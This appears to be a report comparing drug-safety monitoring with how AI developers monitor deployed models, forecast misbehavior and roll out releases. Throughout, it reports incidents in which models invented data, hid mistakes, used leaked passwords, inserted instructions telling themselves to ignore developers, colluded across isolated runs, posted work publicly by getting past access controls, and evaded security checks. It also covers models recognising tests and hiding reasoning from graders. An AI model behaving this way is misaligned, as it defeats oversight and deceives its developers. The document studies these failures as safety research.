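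If a second check were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, it would cut the false alarms to about 100 and keep 810 real failures. But both checks may well wrongly flag the same horror story. If the second check removed only 90% of the false alarms, 10,000 would remain. OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* describes a method of this kind, LASER, which uses simple classifiers to choose which conversations a more expensive reasoning model reviews.

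Even a good second check leaves two difficulties. The first classifier missed 100 failures, which are among 99.9 million unflagged conversations. A reviewer who sampled those at random would have to read about a million to find one, so it is hard to confirm that the classifier's sensitivity is 90%. The number of flags is also a poor measure of whether the model is getting worse. If users started writing slightly different stories and the specificity fell from 99.9% to 99.899%, there would be 1,000 more false alarms, which is more than the number of real failures the classifier catches.

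For the same reason, a judge's accuracy in a test may not carry over to real traffic. Sheahan tested AI judges on a collection with more bad behavior than ordinary use. GPT-5 did better than OpenAI's older reasoning models, but a larger share of any judge's flags will be false when real failures are rarer.

### Incident databases

People outside the companies can't search the logs, so they rely mostly on public databases of things that have gone wrong. Balendran and colleagues mention the AI Incident Database and a similar one, AIAAIC, and cite a count of 10,196 "incidents and hazards" since 2014.

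The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to sort press reports. The monitor counts an event as an incident if harm has occurred and as a hazard if harm is merely plausible. One incident entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), describes a model that deleted people's files and databases without permission. One hazard entry, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), describes a company reorganization.

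These collections of AI incidents show what kinds of failure are possible. They are less useful for measurement than a drug database, because an event usually has to interest a journalist before it is included. They also don't record how much AI is used, so if the count doubles in a year, AI may have become more dangerous, more popular or more newsworthy.

### Where a log is better than a case report

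An AI developer has advantages over a drug regulator. It knows how many conversations took place, so it can calculate a failure rate instead of comparing shares of reports. Its log also includes failures that no user would have reported.

Monitoring can also be faster for AI than it was for rofecoxib, which Merck sold for more than five years before withdrawing it. According to AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, OpenAI has used GPT-5.4 to review tens of millions of records of coding agents working inside the company, and flags misbehavior within 30 minutes. The system found every incident that employees had reported, along with others that would have gone unnoticed.

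Frozen weights also make the cause of a failure easier to find, because investigators can replay the failure as often as they like. Balendran and colleagues suggest that investigators remove or replace one part of the system at a time to find the one that caused the error. In a hospital, the faulty part might be the scanner, the software that prepares the images or the way staff read the result.

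Replaying a conversation shows why the model gave a certain reply, but not whether the reply led the user to stop taking a medicine or whether the user would have stopped anyway. Drug researchers can tolerate not knowing how a drug acts on the body because their trials measure what happens to patients. The drug analogy is weakest here because replaying conversations doesn't measure outcomes.

### Harm outside the chat

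Sheahan gives an example of harm that almost went unrecorded. A user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data but didn't make clear whether it should remove a few cells or whole rows. The model wrote code that deleted whole rows, without suggesting a backup, and the user lost all their data. The code didn't look obviously wrong, so the judge could identify the failure only because the user came back and complained.

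Agents can do more of their harm outside their developer's systems. In September 2026, outside researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had filled a German software developers' wiki with text. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI already knew about the episode, but the public learned of it from records that OpenAI didn't control.

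Detecting slower effects on people requires following users over time. In 2025, Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT every day for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. Participants who chose to use it more tended to be lonelier at the end, but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more. Everyone used ChatGPT, so the study couldn't compare using a chatbot with not using one. It is still closer to a drug trial than any search of usage logs is, and larger, longer versions seem feasible.

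AI developers can run randomized trials far more easily than drug companies, by giving a new version to a randomly chosen half of their users. But they usually can't compare what happens to the two groups afterward, such as how often people in each go to the hospital.

### Traffic that nobody checks

A log is complete only for the traffic that someone collects and examines. Sheahan used only conversations from users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Contracts with business customers often restrict such use, and developers get no logs from downloaded open-weight models.

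Coverage can also depend on which interface a request goes through. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for programmers, describes a system that checks whether agents are following users' instructions when they take consequential actions, such as transferring sensitive data. It covers requests sent through one of OpenAI's interfaces but not through another, Chat Completions, where other safety checks apply. Even where the system works fully, it reviews actions after the agent has begun them, so it may stop a conversation only after harm has occurred. OpenAI warns that the system can miss problems and flag legitimate work, and that its alerts don't form a complete history.

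Missing traffic does little harm if it resembles the rest. But suppose that a fifth of all traffic goes unchecked and fails ten times as often. If the measured failure rate is r, the true overall rate is

0.8r + 0.2 × 10r = 2.8r

Monitored traffic can't show whether unmonitored traffic is riskier or safer. Unmonitored traffic could easily be riskier than average, since businesses give agents access to valuable systems and people with bad intentions have a reason to prefer models that nobody monitors. It could also be safer, if companies supervise their agents more closely than individuals do.

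Drug trials leave people out too, but a pharmacist's records will usually include them once the drug is on sale.

### Who judges the evidence

An AI developer usually decides what to look for in its logs, grades what it finds and chooses what to publish, with a great deal of money at stake. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company learns of possible incidents from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press, then investigates them and decides whether the law requires a report.

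Drug companies have the same conflict of interest. Merck paid for the trials of rofecoxib and interpreted the first warning in its own favor. But in medicine, outsiders can check a company's conclusions. The FDA can demand a company's trial data, and Graham and colleagues could study Kaiser's patients without Merck's permission. Outsiders can test a public AI model, but the developer controls the record of how it behaves in use.

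Regulators can also take a drug off the market, though companies often act first, as Merck did. Balendran and colleagues cite an average of more than 1,300 drug recalls a year, including corrections as well as removals. Powers over AI models are newer. The European Commission can ask a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model and can fine one that doesn't comply. The US government's temporary restriction of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows that governments can act quickly if they choose to. Withdrawing a model that runs only on its developer's servers takes minutes, while a drug recall has to reach pharmacies and people's homes. Nobody can recall open weights, because other people already have copies.

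### A product that can affect its own record

An AI model can affect what its developer finds out about its behavior, whereas a drug can't persuade a patient not to report a side effect. In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of model misbehavior, several of which involved models affecting what OpenAI could find out. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) shows that all six came from unreleased models or training runs.

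When a task outgrows a model's context, the model can write a summary to replace the earlier text. OpenAI found 27 summaries in which an unreleased model had added unauthorized instructions, including some to ignore the developer's messages. During its training, GPT-5.6 Sol left instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data. Another model, looking for company earnings, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for exposed passwords to data services and used one it found. When it still couldn't get the earnings, it made them up.

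*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the others. Models uploaded files to public websites, in one case despite instructions to use only local files. Models in separate training runs, which were supposed to be isolated, also used an internal software store as a message board to exchange requests and answers.

OpenAI did find these cases, which counts in favor of its monitoring, and they don't show that released models often behave this way. But drug monitoring assumes that the product doesn't influence the evidence about it, and these cases undermine that assumption for AI models. If a model hides one error in ten, its record will look better than it should, and if it gets better at hiding errors, its record will improve even though its error rate hasn't changed. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute report in *Evidence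 & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected.

Freezing the weights helps monitoring a little. A frozen model can't learn from past detections, so a monitor that works against it today should keep working on similar tasks, though it may not work on the next model.

### Reporting duties

Until recently, no law required AI developers to report failures as drug companies must. The European Union and California now require reports, but mostly for severe events.

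The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) explains that Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, while Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the main compliance deadline for one large group of high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) criticizes the postponement as mostly a way to gain time.

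The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets the reporting deadlines. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists a two-day deadline for incidents that affect critical infrastructure, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* lists the deadlines for security breaches and other serious harm.

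California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include deaths or injuries caused by loss of control of a model. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls, even if no one has been hurt, when the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe.

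OpenAI sets its own deadlines in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which it published with the six reports. Any employee can flag a case, and safety staff then decide how much investigation it needs.

| Rules | Event | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug law | Serious and unexpected suspected reaction | 15 days | FDA |
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | EU and national authorities |
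| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | EU and national authorities |
| EU code | Death | 10 days | EU and national authorities |
| EU code | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | EU and national authorities |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | State of California |
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority |
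| OpenAI | Case ready for disclosure | 6 business days | The public |
| OpenAI | Case needing a minor investigation | 12 business days | The public |

OpenAI's deadlines look strict compared with the others, and it publishes its reports. But complex cases, especially those involving other companies, go on a slower track, and legal or security concerns can delay publication of the details. OpenAI also decides which track each case goes on. Employees who disagree with a decision not to disclose can appeal only to the company's senior leaders. OpenAI disclosed the earliest of the six incidents about eleven months after it happened in October 2025.

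The wiki episode shows a gap in the legal duties. As The Next Web points out, it fits none of the EU code's categories neatly, since it involved neither a clear security breach nor serious harm. A drug regulator would want a report of an equivalent event. Doctors report reactions before anyone knows whether the drug caused them, and the regulator looks for patterns that no single doctor could see. AI rules mostly require developers to report only events they have already judged serious, so small failures at several companies might never reach anyone who could spot the pattern.

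Developers may also fear that a report will count against them. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission says reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though the law firm doubts whether this will hold in practice. The Commission also warns that by the time a company learns of an incident, the evidence is often scattered and easily overwritten, and it wants companies to keep records continuously.

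*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. OpenAI now supports mandatory national rules in the US, and *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) promises that the company will back state laws until Congress passes a national one.

### Borrowing from medicine

In 2021, the medical researcher Peter Embi proposed the name "algorithmovigilance" for monitoring the harms of algorithms in health care. Balendran and colleagues worked out which drug safety practices this monitoring could adopt. They want hospitals to keep evaluating an AI system after approval, in different places and with different patients. They also want staff and patients to be able to report suspected errors, investigators to look for causes, and everyone to use the same terms.

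The proposed case report would include the version of the AI system, the hardware and software, the events that led up to the error and the working conditions. Automatic logs often leave out working conditions. For example, a log may record that a model misread a scan, but not that a nurse was using a new machine at the end of a double shift.

Like drug companies, they would also give doctors a table of known failures by seriousness and frequency, and patients a plain leaflet. In the standard table for drugs, a reaction is "very rare" if it affects fewer than one patient in 10,000. A chatbot with a billion conversations a day could have almost 100,000 failures a day in that category, so a table for chatbots would need several more rows for rarer failures.

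Some pieces of such a system now exist. The OECD has drawn up a common framework for reporting incidents, and the Commission's draft guidance is meant to match it. California has a public authority to receive reports. OpenAI has a public page for its own reports and sends business customers automatic alerts about their agents. But each company still decides what counts as a failure, and no public database combines their reports with data on how much each model is used. Independent researchers also lack records like Kaiser's, which would let them compare outcomes for people who used a model with outcomes for similar people who didn't.

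Time may be a harder problem than any of these. A drug can stay the same for decades while its maker gives regulators periodic updates. Even with good trials and health records, establishing that rofecoxib was dangerous enough to withdraw took about five years. In that time, a developer would probably replace a chatbot model several times. Researchers might not prove that a model had harmed people until everyone had stopped using it, and they would then have to work out whether its successors cause the same harm.

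## Forecasts of misbehavior checked against real traffic

Harm to users can take years to prove, but within weeks of a release developers can count the misbehavior that shows up in their logs. These counts allow a fairly direct test of premise 2. If failure rates are steady, a developer should be able to forecast them before releasing a model and then check the forecasts against real use. Williams and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's ChatGPT models.

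### Replaying old conversations

Their method, deployment simulation, starts with real conversations between users and the current model. Software picks a user's message at random, deletes everything after it and has the new, unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior, and an AI grader labels the known kinds. The share of replies with each label is the forecast. The researchers then freeze the forecast and the grading instructions, and run the same grader on the new model's conversations with users after release.

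In the failure formula, let q_old and q_new be the traffic before and after the release, and let f_old and f_new be the two models' chances of misbehaving in a particular way. Three rates matter:

Old model's rate = Σ q_old(x) f_old(x)

Forecast = Σ q_old(x) f_new(x)

New model's rate = Σ q_new(x) f_new(x)

The forecast is based on how the new model behaves on old traffic, so it will be accurate if the change in traffic has little effect on the rate of misbehavior. If replacing the model affects that rate more than the change in traffic does, the forecast should also be more accurate than assuming the old rate will continue.

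The study covered 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. About half of its 20 categories of misbehavior were forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Many of the rest were forms of dishonesty, such as the model claiming to have finished work it hadn't done.

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. The researchers registered them publicly before the release, then revised them on April 20, 2026, after making the simulation more realistic. People were already using GPT-5.4 by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the results. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the researchers applied the method in hindsight.

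### How accurate the forecasts were

The simulation was good at predicting whether misbehavior would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with one of OpenAI's usual tests, which uses difficult prompts from conversations where earlier models misbehaved. Among 13 categories of forbidden content whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%). The usual test did so in seven (54%), which is about what chance would produce.

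The simulation's lead over the difficult prompts is less impressive than it looks. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties on extremism, where neither the old model nor the new one ever failed the test. Only four of the 13 cases come from the blind forecasts, though the simulation got all four right and the difficult prompts got two. With smaller changes included, the simulation got 20 of 27 right and the difficult prompts got 16.

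Forecasting the exact rate is harder. The median forecast in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) was off by a factor of 1.5. Across 60 combinations of category and model, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

But much of the correlation arises because some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4 concealed uncertainty about 50 times as often as it produced extremist content, and almost any sensible forecast would get that roughly right. Calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for the guess that GPT-5.2's rates would continue.

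These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

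The simulation correctly predicted a sharp rise in false claims about tools and a fall in needless requests for confirmation. But for concealed uncertainty, invented facts and calculator hacking, the old rates would have been more accurate forecasts than the simulation's. In calculator hacking, the model uses the web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this would become rarer, but it became more common, and the forecast was 21 times too low.

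The forecasts did not beat the old rates overall, contrary to what Williams and colleagues had predicted. They were closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse, by a margin that could easily be due to chance. They did better in eight of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold, but that comparison favors the simulation because the old rates assume no change, so they are bound to do badly in categories picked for having changed.

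The researchers also report that they had miscopied GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The error favored their method by making the old rate look like a much worse predictor than it was.

The old rates' success as forecasts is mildly encouraging for someone relying on a model's record. In nine of the 20 categories, the rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, even though both the model and the traffic had changed. But extremist content became about five times as common, and false claims about tools roughly tripled.

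### Changed traffic or a faulty simulation

A forecast can go wrong because the traffic changed or because the simulation didn't match the real service. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues used the comparison mentioned earlier, in which GPT-5.4 continued both GPT-5.2's conversations and its own. Let S_old and S_new be the simulated rates for GPT-5.4 on old and new traffic, and let r be its real rate. Then

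S_old / r = (S_old / S_new) × (S_new / r)

The ratio S_old / S_new measures the effect of changed traffic, which was at most a factor of about 2.5, and S_new / r measures the effect of an imperfect simulation. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the simulation must have caused an error of at least a factor of eight.

The traffic comparison covers a gap of about ten weeks, since the old conversations date from December 11 to January 31 and the new ones from March 12 to March 26.

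A model's behavior may depend on the system that serves it as well as on its weights. The same weights, given conversations from the same traffic, produced calculator hacking at least eight times less often in the simulation than in ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues suspect that most of the simulation error arose because they generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed. When OpenAI later had GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations, the simulated and real rates still differed by a median factor of 1.5.

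The study also found that the typical rate varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, except in the top quarter, where replacing the model made the bigger difference. Taken at face value, the finding means that a typical failure rate can go out of date before the model is replaced.

Besides OpenAI's changes to the system prompt, chance probably contributed to this variation. The study sampled about 200,000 GPT-5 conversations over 14 weeks, or roughly 14,000 a week. Misbehavior with a rate of 5 in 100,000 would usually appear once or not at all in a week's sample, so its measured rate would vary from week to week even if nothing had changed.

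The 2.5-fold figure is better evidence about traffic, but it compares averages over several weeks, which could hide a short spike.

### Conversations from 2023 and 2024

Much older conversations are a harder test. WildChat is a public collection of about a million chats from April 2023 to May 2024, whose users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to let researchers publish their conversations. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies to 100,000 of these chats. Forecasts from these replies were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. They were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would do better.

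The way people use chatbots has changed considerably, so an average error below threefold is surprisingly good. It suggests that the failure rate in ordinary chat depends heavily on the model and only weakly on the mix of conversations.

Some forecasts missed by much more than the average. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study that added two older models, found that 95% of forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. In six categories related to agents' work, such as lying about tools, errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. About two-thirds of the sampled chats contained at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Such short chats reveal little about how an agent will handle a long task.

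Public chats let people compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Petri, an automated testing tool from Anthropic, had also scored 11 of the models, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 possible pairs of those models in the same order.

Petri uses invented scenarios to provoke serious misconduct, such as deception or resistance to oversight, so the agreement is striking. Sheahan and Carroll suggest two explanations. Ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency that also affects serious misconduct, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as invented facts. If the second is right, the agreement is weak evidence about serious misconduct. The judge was also an OpenAI model, so it may have favored OpenAI's models.

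### Whether models recognize tests

Real conversations are also less likely than researcher-written tests to look like tests to a model. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use, together with any resulting change in behavior. Freezing the weights doesn't remove this problem, because a frozen model could reliably behave well on inputs that look like tests and badly on others.

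Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that current models' awareness of being tested has already affected tests of whether they behave as their developers intend.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model, called the detector, and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, meaning a test for unintended goals or behavior. They also searched it for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model.

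| Source of transcripts | Detector labeled it a test | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated ChatGPT use | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME, a math exam | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

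The detector labeled between 98.9% and 100% of test transcripts as tests, including those from two other sets of tests. It mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabeled came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

The detector had to answer the question directly, so it may have detected more than a model working on a task would. On the math exam, GPT-5.2 rarely reasoned about grading even though the detector recognized almost every transcript. But the detector's success shows that the transcripts contain clues a model could use.

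Simulated conversations were much closer to real use than to the alignment tests on all three measures. Models showed slightly less awareness of being tested in simulated conversations than in real ones. A comment on the forum version of the paper by Williams and colleagues suggests that tool errors and unexpected file changes make models suspicious, and that simulations without tools have fewer such events.

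Newer models may be more likely to suspect that they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a training run in which evaluation awareness rose from 2% early on to 20.6% late in the run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests by Apollo Research, which looks for deception and sabotage. At the highest reasoning setting, the model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples. Apollo had only three days for testing and concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

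### Forecasting what agents will do

Agents are harder to simulate because each step depends on files, websites and other tools. If researchers let an unreleased model use the real tools, it could cause the harm they are trying to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another AI model make up the tools' responses.

To test how realistic the simulation was, the researchers showed a judge pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. At first the judge chose the simulated run only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the model simulating the tools access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of outside services. After that, the judge chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

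OpenAI has since used this method to forecast how coding agents will behave inside the company. A simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would severely misbehave, such as by deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of real internal use showed an increase of similar size. This is encouraging because forecasts based on public chats had been least accurate for agents.

OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra. Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehavior, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs, versus 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. Astra might therefore have behaved better partly because it suspected it was being tested.

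OpenAI checked this by leaving out every task on which either model had shown awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. Metagaming was also about as common in the simulation as in real use. These are sensible checks, but they can't detect suspicions that a model doesn't write down.

### What the forecasts leave out

The main study excluded business customers, API requests, OpenAI's coding product Codex, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the accuracy figures apply only to the remaining traffic. The method also tests only one reply at a time, although testing several didn't noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments.

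OpenAI says its experiments also can't measure behavior that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, so it treats the method as a supplement to adversarial testing rather than a replacement.

The method can also miss misbehavior that is common but well hidden. Graders often need to read a model's reasoning to tell deception from an honest mistake, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating information. The same grader produces both the forecast and the later measurement. If it overlooks some kind of deception, both numbers will be too low and the forecast will seem accurate.

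After examining GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warned that a sharp fall in observed misbehavior could make it more worried, because models might have learned to evade detection. METR says ordinary testing before release can't determine whether this has happened, since that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

The forecasting method has also been difficult to keep fixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) included forecasts and called the method "still experimental". By the time OpenAI released GPT-5.6, it had changed the simulation so much that it couldn't fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts against real use. It said it would prioritize such checks in future.

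OpenAI trained the models, wrote the grading instructions, ran the simulations and measured the results. It deserves credit for publishing results that count against its own method, including the failure to beat the old rates. But outsiders can't repeat the main study without the private conversations. They can make their own forecasts with WildChat, but would still need OpenAI's data to check those forecasts.

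Williams and colleagues also caution that their results don't show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. The four models in the study were closely related, were released over about seven months, and were used for broadly similar things. If a new model were the first that could manage a company's accounts for a month without supervision, old conversations would contain hardly any requests for that, so replaying more of them wouldn't help.

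## Staged rollouts and the record of iterative deployment

A developer can find out how people will use a model that can do something new only by letting them use it. In a staged rollout, the developer limits exposure by giving the model to a small group, checks what happens, and then either enlarges the group or goes back to the old model. Premise 3 relies on this process to catch problems early.

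### From employees to everyone

A rollout usually starts with employees, whose use the developer can monitor closely and who can explain what went wrong. Trusted partners, such as selected businesses or security firms, get the model next. Then a small share of ordinary users get it, often chosen at random so that the developer can compare them with everyone else. Finally, the developer releases it to all users.

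The table shows what each stage could reveal in an imaginary service with 100 million conversations a day. The last column uses the rule of three.

| Stage | Conversations a day | Days | Total conversations | Rarest failure with a 95% chance of appearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 50,000 | 10 | 500,000 | 1 in 167,000 |
| Trusted partners | 100,000 | 10 | 1 million | 1 in 333,000 |
| 1% of users | 1 million | 3 | 3 million | 1 in 1 million |
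| 10% of users | 10 million | 3 | 30 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Everyone, first day | 100 million | 1 | 100 million | 1 in 33 million |

Three days at 1%, for example, gives 3 million trials, which is enough to reveal a once-in-a-million failure 95% of the time.

The developer also needs a rule for stopping, preferably written before anyone has seen the results. Suppose the old model failed in a particular way once in a million conversations. If the new model is no worse, the 1% stage will produce about three such failures, and luck alone will produce eight or more only about 1% of the time. So the developer decides to return to the old model if there are eight or more. This rule will stop the rollout 98% of the time if the new model fails five times as often as the old one, but only 26% of the time if it fails twice as often.

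Staging helps mostly because people take time to respond. Suppose an alarm goes off after k failures, and the developer then needs T days to find the cause and restore the old model. If the service has v conversations a day on the new model and its failure rate is p, the total number of failures is about

H = k + pvT

Let p be 1 in 10,000, k be 20 and T be two days. If 1% of users have the new model, there will be about 220 failures before the old model is back, compared with about 20,020 if everyone has it.

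### What a small stage can't show

Some failures won't appear at the 1% stage, however carefully the developer checks. A person may take months to become dependent on a chatbot's advice, and a three-day stage ends long before that.

Other failures appear only when many agents use the new model, such as bad instructions that spread between agents through shared files. Each copy of a bad instruction might lead to two more if every agent used the new model, but to only about 0.02 more if 1% of them did. The instructions would therefore almost never spread during a 1% trial, but would multiply after the full release.

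Attackers may also need more time than a rollout stage lasts, or may not bother with a model that few people can use. In Anthropic's public jailbreak challenge, nobody got through all eight levels until the sixth day.

### The case for small steps

In 2019, before it came to favor early release, OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, a much weaker predecessor of today's models, because it worried about malicious use. OpenAI now attributes that decision to a belief that AI would go suddenly from solving toy problems to transforming the world. If that were true, developers could prepare only by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need.

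The company now expects a series of increasingly useful systems. On that view, the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Releasing a model lets developers see how people misuse it, gives society time to adapt, and lets people benefit sooner.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a similar case in a 2023 statement that Willison quoted. He argued that predictions about AI can contain unnoticed errors and that "early and frequent contact with reality" is one way to avoid them. He also suggested that a developer could take very small steps by releasing successive checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in one training run) instead of occasional major upgrades.

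Brockman's later position is more guarded. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), which he wrote with chief executive Sam Altman, Brockman still calls it imperative to build smarter AI but also wants limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

The case for small steps assumes that a small gain in ability brings only a small change in behavior, and that new failures will show up while they are still mild enough to correct. OpenAI's history provides a test of each assumption.

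### The flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and supported impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what happened.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for answers like those users had marked with a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

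The new version went through four kinds of checks:

- Automated tests of ability and personality generally looked good.
- Safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide.
- Experienced staff tried the model, and some said that it felt slightly off.
- A small number of users received it in a trial, and they seemed to like it.

None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, though OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company released the model despite the testers' unease because its metrics were good.

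The trial was a proper stage in a rollout, but it measured whether users liked the model, and flattery tends to make people like a model more. A larger trial helps only if it measures the right thing, so ten times as many users would just have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

OpenAI began the full release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the model's flattery. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Some people therefore had the faulty model for up to five days.

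About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), so many people were exposed. Users noticed quickly, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints that the model was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. Restoring the old weights fixed the model but couldn't undo any decisions users had already made on its advice.

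The episode counts against the assumption that small steps are safe. OpenAI had expected a fairly subtle update and hadn't announced it. The new version behaved differently enough to alarm people, though it was not much more capable than the old one. OpenAI concluded that there is no such thing as a small launch. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, let poor behavior block a release even when the metrics look good, and sometimes invite volunteers to try a model first.

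Brockman's checkpoints might still help, because a developer that changes less at a time can find the cause of a fault more easily. But each checkpoint would need its own tests and would build up only a short record, as with Composer's frequent releases.

### The long-running model

The model that OpenAI paused in 2026 never reached the public. OpenAI had built it to work alone for very long periods, and it had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Employees were using it under monitoring when it began to misbehave in ways the company's tests had missed.

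Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but the new one, according to OpenAI, often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, the model was told to share its work only inside the company, but the instructions for the task itself called for posting it publicly. The model wrongly followed the task instructions, getting past controls on its internet access to publish the work on a public website. In another case, it evaded a security check while trying to reach other systems' private solutions.

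Tests designed for short tasks were unlikely to reveal this, because a model that stops after ten minutes can't find a weakness that takes an hour to find. OpenAI's safeguards also judged each action separately, but the problem came from the combined effect of a series of actions that each looked acceptable.

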